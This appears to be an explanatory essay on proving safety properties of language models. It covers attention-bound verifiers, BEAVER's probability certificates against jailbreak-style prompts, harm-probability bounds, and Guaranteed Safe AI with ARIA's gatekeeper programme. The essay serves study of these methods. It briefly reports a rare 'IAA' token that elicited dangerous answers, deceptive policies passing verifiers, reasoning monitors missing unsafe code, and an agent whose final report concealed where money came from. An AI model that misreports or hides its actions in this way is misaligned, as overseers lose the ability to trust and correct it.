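Zhang and colleagues' proofs about GPT-2 cover which tokens a single attention head attends to, but people who deploy a language model care about the text it generates. To get guarantees about that text, some researchers are extending bound propagation through attention, so that a verifier might eventually bound the model's output over a whole set of inputs. Others fix a prompt and prove limits on the probability of a bad response, without bounding anything inside the network.

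### Bounds through attention

An attention head computes three vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The head's output for that token is the weighted average of the values.

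A ReLU network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. An attention head also multiplies quantities that both change with the input, and interval arithmetic bounds such products loosely. Suppose a token attends to itself, and its query and key both equal a number x between −1 and 1. The score is x², which is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives it a lower bound of −1.

The softmax adds another problem because each attention weight depends on every score. At this stage a verifier usually has an interval for each score and needs the minimum of some weighted sum of the attention weights, which *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) computes exactly. For example, if three tokens each have an exponentiated score between 1 and 2, each attention weight lies between 0.2 and 0.5. For the sum −w1 + w2 + 3w3, choosing the worst value of each weight separately gives −0.5 + 0.2 +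 0.6 = 0.3, but those weights add up to only 0.9. Requiring them to sum to 1, as Zhang and colleagues do, raises the bound to 0.4, which is still below the true minimum of 0.5.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that one can always reach the minimum by setting the scores of the tokens with the smallest coefficients to the upper ends of their intervals and the other scores to the lower ends. With three tokens, there are four cases to try, with values 1, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. With 49 tokens, there are 50 cases, compared with 2^49 possible combinations of ends. No verifier given only the score intervals can get a better bound.

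They tested the method on small image classifiers that treat patches of a picture as tokens. The first task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 patches per image and changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. The method certified 77.8 per cent of the correctly classified images, compared with 20.3 per cent under ordinary bound propagation. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. A more complete model, which also had the layers that normally follow attention, classified 70.8 per cent of clothing pictures correctly. With changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, the certified share of all its test pictures rose from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent. None of these models had more than one transformer block, whereas GPT-2 small has 12. The certificates still covered only local robustness, meaning that no change within the limit would make the model mislabel a given image.

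Rezazadeh and Davoodi, in *Vertex-Softmax*, attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax attention. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, attributes it to the product of query and key. A fast algorithm can find an attention head's exact worst case if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens if the query also varies and the tokens range over boxes. The two papers are compatible because *Vertex-Softmax* is exact only for scores that vary independently, and a varying query changes all the scores together.

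Ataei also explains part of why bound propagation gives loose bounds. Suppose a perturbation moves two values by a and b, where a² + b² is at most 1, and the network adds the two squares. The total is at most 1, but a method that bounds each operation separately has to allow up to 1 for each square, which gives a bound of 2. In GPT-2 small's layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors of 768 numbers, the corresponding overestimate is a factor of 767. Searching for better slopes, as α,β-CROWN does, cannot remove this looseness within a layer.

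Ataei's own certificate uses semidefinite programming to bound an attention head as a whole. When a small perturbation is halved, its effect also halves, but the certificate's error falls to about a quarter. Ataei tried the certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with five prompts of about 20 tokens. When each token's vector could move by 0.1 per cent of its length, the median error was 0.9 per cent of the range over which the head's output could move. When the vectors could move by 1 per cent, the median error rose to 13.5 per cent of that range. Bound propagation gave looser bounds on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

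These perturbations, like Zhang and colleagues', are probably too small to turn one prompt into another. Swapping words from a fixed list would be closer to what users do, and Ataei's theory also gives the exact worst case for such swaps in a single attention head. But the certificate covers only how far that head's output moves in a chosen direction. It doesn't show whether the output is good or bad, and a proof about the resulting text would also have to cover all the later layers.

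### Adding up probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10^83 possible 16-token responses, too many to check, but a small number of them may have most of the probability.

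Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use this to prove upper and lower limits on the probability that the response to a given prompt is acceptable. Their verifier builds a tree of partial responses and always takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the response on that branch is unfinished, the verifier runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next tokens. If the response is complete, a program called an oracle checks whether it is acceptable.

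Suppose the only rule is that a response must not contain a certain word. The model starts with "No" with probability 0.8 and with "Well" with probability 0.2. After "No" it stops with probability 0.775, so the complete response "No", which is acceptable, has probability 0.8 × 0.775 = 0.62. After "Well" the forbidden word follows with probability 0.15, so responses with a total probability of 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 are unacceptable, however they continue. The remaining 0.35 is spread over many rarer continuations that the verifier has not explored. The probability of an acceptable response is therefore between 0.62, if all of these are unacceptable, and 0.97, if all of them are acceptable.

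Exploring more branches can only narrow the interval, so the user can stop at any point and still have a valid result. The user sets a tolerance, a probability below which branches may stay unresolved. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that taking the most probable branch first reaches any tolerance with the fewest runs of the model.

They call a prompt risky if the verifier proves that more than 10 per cent of the probability lies on unacceptable responses, and safe if it proves that at least 90 per cent lies on acceptable ones. Otherwise the prompt is open, as in the example. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

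- In the privacy task, a response must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails.
- In the coding task, it must not match a set of rules that detect insecure C and C++ code.
- In the toxicity task, a neural classifier called Detoxify must not score the response, or any opening part of it, at 0.5 or more.

Each task had 300 prompts, drawn at random from a bank that combines requests with instructions designed to make a model misbehave. Responses were cut off after 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, and the average limits on the acceptable share for toxicity.

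| Model | Privacy (risky / safe / open) | Coding | Toxicity | Acceptable share, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 0.68 to 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 0.00 to 0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 0.57 to 0.79 |
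| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 0.02 to 0.24 |

Checking one prompt took about two minutes in the coding and toxicity tasks and 3.5 seconds in the privacy task. With 32 prompts checked at once, all 300 prompts of a task took under 25 minutes on one GPU, or two GPUs for the largest model.

Each of these certificates covers a single prompt. Because the prompts are a random sample from a bank of 10,000 privacy prompts, the counts also show, with 95 per cent confidence, that each of the five models is risky on at least 42 per cent of the bank. That figure applies to one kind of attack, not to what ordinary users type. The certificates also assume that the software draws tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities, which many deployed systems don't do.

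A small numerical problem also remains. When the team repeated a run with larger limits on computation, up to two prompts per category changed, partly because the server's probabilities vary slightly from run to run. This is a mild form of the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited between a proof and a running system.

### Proving harm and proving safety

Proving that a model is risky is much easier with this method than proving that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In 301 cases, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking concluded in its reasoning that it should refuse a toxic request, but the verifier could certify only one of the answers as safe. A refusal can be worded in so many ways that each wording is too improbable for the verifier to explore.

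Proofs of harm were more informative in the same experiment. Of 164 reasoning chains in which the model drafted code that passed the security rules, 80 led to answers that the verifier certified as risky. In the cases the team inspected, the draft had stopped just before the dangerous line, so the answer did not contradict it. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would still have missed the problem.

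Lowering the tolerance helps slowly. The table shows averages per prompt for Qwen3-4B on the coding task.

| Tolerance | Share left unresolved | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39% | 219 |
| 0.001 | 25% | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 15% | 6,126 |

If this pattern continued, reducing the unresolved share to one in a million would take about 25 more steps, each with at least five times as many runs as the one before. This extrapolation is crude, and prompts with short, predictable answers are far easier to resolve. In the privacy task, the average unresolved share never exceeded 4.3 per cent. But the scheme can count a prompt as "safe" even if it produces an unacceptable response one time in ten, which falls far short of an alignment guarantee.

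Ordinary sampling often takes less computation if one accepts a small chance of error. If 300 random responses to a prompt are all acceptable, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of responses to it are unacceptable. With 32-token responses, this takes at most 9,600 runs of the model. The verifier used 6,126 runs and left 15 per cent unresolved.

Wadhwa and colleagues report that their method, BEAVER, certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity as a sampling-based verifier. That verifier is a weak baseline, because it only adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses it has seen and makes no statistical inference. If the true rate of toxic responses were 10 per cent or less, a sample of five would contain four or more toxic ones less than once in 2,000 attempts. Drawing five responses takes at most 160 model runs, compared with an average of 595 for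 BEAVER on Gemma-3-12B. When failures are frequent, a proof therefore adds little certainty to what a small sample already gives.

Proof has a clearer advantage for very rare failures. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove lower limits on the probability of a harmful response. They search the same kind of tree but prefer branches that look likely to turn harmful. To find these branches, they use the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless responses as a direction that signals harm. Every harmful response the search finds adds its exact probability to the total, so a poorly chosen direction can weaken the limit but not make it false. The same is true of a wrong interpretation in a compact proof.

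In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. A response counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, random sampling found no harmful response, while the search proved that the probability of one was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. If the true probability is near that lower bound, sampling would need over two million responses on average to find one. For Microsoft's Phi-4, on a similar question about an authorised, peaceful use, the proved lower bound was only about 10⁻¹⁴.

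The method does not prove an upper limit on the probability of harm. Nazeri and colleagues instead estimate one by sampling, which in the Llama experiment put the probability below about 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The lower limit was less than one in a million, which leaves a wide range between the two. The search also found a rare opening token, "IAA", after which a model answered the dangerous question. Developers could train against such examples.

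Wadhwa and colleagues later compared the two methods on 50 prompts per task, using their own implementation of the search by Nazeri and colleagues. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 47 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, and the search certified 20. For Qwen3-4B, the numbers were 8 and 6. But the comparison used the 10 per cent threshold, so it did not test the very small probabilities for which Nazeri and colleagues designed their method. With its usual tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would leave most branches with such small probabilities unexplored.

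### What robustness research supplied

The work on attention comes directly from robustness verification. *Vertex-Softmax* is a component for a CROWN-family verifier, and Ataei builds on semidefinite certificates and compares the result with CROWN-family verifiers. These methods are still meant to cover every input in a set, but so far they handle only single heads or one-block models.

BEAVER is based only partly on robustness verification. One of its researchers, Gagandeep Singh, published robustness verifiers in 2018 and 2019. Like them, BEAVER computes sound bounds and uses a form of branch and bound, but it does not use relaxation or bound propagation, and it does not need certified training. It runs the network on one specific sequence of tokens at a time and reads off the probabilities. A larger network only makes each run slower, so BEAVER can handle a model about 500 times the size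 of VGGNet-16, the competition's largest network. Nazeri and colleagues drew mainly on the formal verification of random processes and on interpretability.

These proofs can handle such large models only because they no longer cover a set of inputs. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, explain why that coverage is hard to recover. In the worst case, a verifier that treats the model as a black box must query every input up to a given length to cover them all, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with that length. This argument doesn't apply to bound propagation, which uses the model's weights, but that method faces the difficulty of propagating bounds through attention.

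Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a number attached to each transition, which established algorithms can check. The idea comes from formal language theory, not from robustness research. Their construction covers only single-layer transformers and requires running the model on every pair of strings up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a length of two, this takes about 5 × 10^20 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the length, which is the problem they wanted to avoid.

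They also doubt that Lipschitz constraints, which have succeeded in certifying image models, will transfer to language models. Attention has to switch sharply between tokens to work, and Lipschitz constraints suppress this by limiting how fast the output can change. This makes it less likely that certified training will carry over to language models, but it is an argument, not an experiment with a large model.

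Another approach is to use certified filters, which provide guarantees about a wrapper around the model. Erase-and-check, for example, deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. If an attacker has added a limited number of tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original, so a filter that recognises the original will also stop the altered prompt. This certificate has the same purpose as a robustness certificate, but it covers only harmful prompts that the filter already recognises, and it guarantees nothing about what the model does with prompts that get through. Anyone with the model's weights can also remove the filter.

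None of these methods covers an agent that acts over many steps. The tree search is impractical for long texts. If each token had probability 0.99, a 32-token response would have probability 0.72, but a 10,000-token run would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. No practical search could gather enough complete runs to prove that most of them are acceptable. The probabilities of what an agent reads between its own outputs are also unknown. Wadhwa and colleagues cite frameworks that certify conversations with several turns and an agent's choice of tools, but those frameworks give statistical guarantees based on sampling or randomized smoothing.

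Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could use their verifier to help decide whether a model is fit to deploy, and that a model's documentation could state a certified rate of risky prompts. For comparison, if the 54,000 programming tasks in OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra had been independent and produced no failures, one could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on such tasks was below one in 18,000. BEAVER could not prove a useful limit for even one such task if the task ran to thousands of tokens.

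## Guaranteed Safe AI and the move from the network to its surroundings

BEAVER's certificates cover only the text a model produces, but whether a response does harm depends on what people or machines do with it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed extending proofs to those consequences. The seventeen researchers include Sanjit Seshia, who had already called for verified AI, and Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Reluplex*.

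Most verifiers prove input-output properties. Dalrymple and colleagues also want input-outcome properties, which relate what an AI system receives to what happens in the world as a result. Proving an input-outcome property requires a description of how the world responds, which shifts much of the work from the network to its surroundings.

### Three components and their levels

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns the possible next states. It may return a set of probability distributions when the probabilities are unknown. The specification gives each combination of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets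 hurt. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. This framework adds probabilities to Seshia's older scheme of system, environment and property.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
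| World model (0 to 5) | None, with all assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

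"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" rates the verifier, the specification and the world model on separate scales, and counts a guarantee as strong only if the verifier reaches level 8 or above. A robustness certificate would reach level 9, which requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. Its specification would rank at about level 3, as a limited property written by hand, and it needs no world model because it makes no claim about the world. On these scales, robustness research has improved the verifier but done almost nothing for the specification or the world model.

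### A proposal checked before it takes effect

Suppose an AI system controls the inlet of a town's water tank, which overflows above 100 cubic metres. Every hour it proposes how much water to let in. The world model is

next level = current level + inflow − demand

where the gauge is accurate to within 1 cubic metre and the town uses between 5 and 15 cubic metres an hour. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100.

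The gauge reads 80 and the system proposes an inflow of 22. The highest possible next level is 81 + 22 − 5 = 98, so the verifier approves. An inflow of 30 could bring the level to 106, so the verifier would reject it and a simple backup would close the inlet for that hour. The level cannot rise while the inlet is closed. If the tank starts below its limit and the verifier checks every proposal, the tank will never overflow.

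The verifier uses the same interval arithmetic as in the two-neuron network, but applies it to the tank. The check doesn't depend on how the AI system arrived at 22. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that their approach works even if nobody can interpret the system that makes the proposals.

The proof concerns the proposed inflow and the equation, and the equation may be wrong. If engineers shut a water main for repairs and demand drops to zero, the level will reach at least 101 and the tank will overflow, even though the proof contains no mistake. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a year of hourly decisions, this lower bound is only 0.016 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.1 per cent if ε is one in a million.

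Someone still has to estimate ε, the hourly chance of a surprise. To show from records alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that ε is below one in a million, the town would need about three million hours, or 340 years, without a surprise. A proof about outcomes therefore still depends on records, the kind of evidence it was meant to improve on. Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to compare observations with the world model while the system runs, and to hand control to a backup if the two don't match.

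### Where network verifiers come in

The verifier for the tank never has to bound a neural network. If the world model used one to forecast demand from the temperature, the verifier would need to find the lowest forecast for any temperature within the thermometer's error, which is an ordinary problem for α,β-CROWN. A verifier must also bound a network when the specification uses one to recognise something that nobody can define, although someone must then trust that network, as with Christiano's overseer. A controller that acts hundreds of times a second may leave no time to check each action, so engineers would have to verify it in advance, as they did with the small drone controllers.

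Dalrymple and colleagues discuss network verification in one paragraph of their review of related research, and repeat Seshia's advice to replace networks with simpler abstractions that are easier to analyse. They look beyond the network mainly because a world model may be much simpler than a policy. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a policy that plays chess well is far more complex. Chess is a favourable example, though, because its rules are complete.

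For software, the verifier can check the code that a model writes. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" gives the example of a language model that translates a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the two programs to be equivalent and the new one to be free of certain security flaws. The world model consists of assumptions about the program's inputs and about what an attacker can do. Nobody has to prove anything about the language model, because its mistakes are acceptable as long as the verifier catches them.

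Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and another of the seventeen, defends this division of labour in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. A proof may be too long for any person to follow, but checking it is far easier than finding it, and a complete proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python. Tegmark suggests that if an AI system can't write the required program directly, a network could be trained to do the task and the algorithm it learned could then be extracted.

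His example is binary addition. A recurrent network, which reads its input step by step, learned from examples how to add. An automatic tool analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that does the same job. Tegmark's team then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly.

It is easy to see how a proof can cover numbers of every length. At each position, the usual method adds two digits a and b and the carry c, writes down a digit d and passes on a new carry c′, so that

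a + b + c = d + 2c′

If the digits written so far, together with the carry, give the correct sum of the digits read so far, this equation ensures that they still do after the next position. Gross and colleagues used their interpretation of a transformer to prove something about the transformer itself. The proof here applies to the extracted program, so developers would use the program and discard the network.

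Unlike addition, many useful skills have no ready-made specification or short algorithm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of extraction among the routes to guaranteed safety, but notes that a physicist can usually program a method for steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their mother. Tegmark expects most of a large language model's parameters to store facts and only a small part to hold the algorithms that people want to verify. If he is right, there is less to verify, but a correct algorithm working from wrong facts can still produce a harmful action.

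### Objections to the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* he argues that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing verifiers. This matters less for Dalrymple and colleagues, who mostly avoid verifying such networks. His other objection applies more to their approach, since a developer who proves that a system is safe relative to a world model must still convince others that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that developers spend the time asking directly which threats exist and why they would or wouldn't be a problem.

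Andrew Dickson develops this objection, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for the situations that matter. Engineers verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but the verification covered only faults in the code. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

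Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate initial data. Dickson thinks that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating years in the life of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took researchers at Google several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

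Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on an earlier proposal for provably safe systems, replied that physicists already have a complete theory of the phenomena in ordinary experience. Engineers also have formal models of their fields, with rules for safe design, and some researchers are translating such models into Lean. He added that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be verifiable.

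This reply's point about design is stronger than its point about physics. Certified training uses the same idea about design, and the tank illustrates it, since a closed inlet makes the worst case easy to calculate. But knowing the fundamental laws of physics does not make it feasible to calculate how a virus affects a body, and engineers usually rely on approximations they have tested for one purpose.

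How much a proof has to cover depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which might require little more than comparing each order with a list. Dickson's simulated body is irrelevant to that specification. But they also propose an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. The critics seem right about this version. Hatfield-Dodds compares a similar proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

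A similar gap exists in software. Programmers can prove that attackers cannot break a particular program, but as another participant in the debate with Omohundro pointed out, it is much harder to prove that the program will never harm something else, for instance by triggering an unknown fault in a database on another company's server. To prove this, the world model would have to include that database and its faults. The problem arises constantly for an agent that works across the internet.

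Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on tests alone. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. That doesn't follow, because ruling out every harmful outcome, as a verifier must, is harder than finding one dangerous plan that works.

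Their comparison with bridges is more helpful. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Dickson accepts that engineering models give useful estimates of this kind but objects to calling them guarantees. By that standard, much of what the programme could achieve for physical systems would be well-founded estimates rather than guarantees.

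More recently, *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objected that a catastrophic policy can pass the verifier if the agent's model of the world is wrong in a basic way. A deceptive policy could even count as optimal if the agent underestimates the risk of detection. The warning about wrong models is sound, but the paper treats the agent's beliefs and the verifier's world model as the same thing. Dalrymple and colleagues keep them separate so that people can audit the world model. They also call for monitoring during use, which addresses the problem but wouldn't catch every wrong model.

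### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA (2025) described the plan as combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. A "gatekeeper" would check what a powerful AI system proposed, as the verifier does for the tank. ARIA hoped that successful uses in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

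In 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning for this plan, then cancelled the grant. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs.

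ARIA then dropped the second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says progress in AI disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This undermined the original plan, because a gatekeeper gives little protection if people can use an equally capable model without one. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having large numbers of AI agents write software and models that come with proofs.

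Ammann does not name the critics in the new thesis, but she partly concedes two of their points. Dickson had asked how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine actually in use. Ammann lists this as an open problem and mentions cryptographic methods and supply-chain security as possible solutions. For climate science, epidemiology and similar fields, she suggests that it may be necessary to verify that a model is consistent instead of correct. This avoids Dickson's demand for complete rules, but it is a much weaker claim and no longer guarantees what will happen.

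Choosing cybersecurity also makes the modelling easier, since the object to verify is itself a program. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, provides a precedent. Its verified components, which included the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs used to require much expert labour, which ARIA expects AI to reduce. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

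Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists grants of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified components, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks them. Applications were due by 1 July 2026. After the call closed, ARIA updated *Safeguarded AI* to say that it would announce the successful teams in the coming months and to invite further proposals from builders.

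Results so far are modest. One early project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified where verified AI might help. It is now working with companies to build and test such systems. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the cybersecurity projects. But ARIA has given up its original aim of demonstrating a general gatekeeper for powerful AI.

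### A side branch that sometimes rejoins

The Guaranteed Safe AI programme fits neither of the two main views very well. It shares the dead-end view's premise that proofs about a network's inputs and outputs leave out what matters most, but its supporters conclude that people should prove other things. The main tools for verified software, such as proof checkers and program logics, come from older work in formal methods rather than from research on robustness to pixel changes, so network robustness is peripheral to that part of the programme.

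Neural network verification becomes relevant to Guaranteed Safe AI again when a system contains learned parts. Ammann's toolkit is meant to handle neural controllers, and its planned forms of evidence include branch and bound and neural certificates such as learned Lyapunov functions. This supports a limited version of the stepping-stone view, in which network verifiers handle forecasts and controllers inside a larger proof. Controllers with more than a few variables would still be hard to verify.

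Checking actions is also different from aligning the system that proposes them. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves safety properties of the interface through which an agent acts, but it excludes truthfulness and deception because they depend on what the agent's words mean. In OpenAI's incident with the test tokens, a gatekeeper with a list of permitted accounts could have blocked the payment, but it would not have detected that the final report concealed where the money came from.

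Agents that write proofs have a similar opportunity to mislead. A proof checker rejects faulty proofs, but it accepts a correct proof of the wrong specification. Ammann expects people and AI systems to write specifications together, and admits that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. Her thesis leaves open whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
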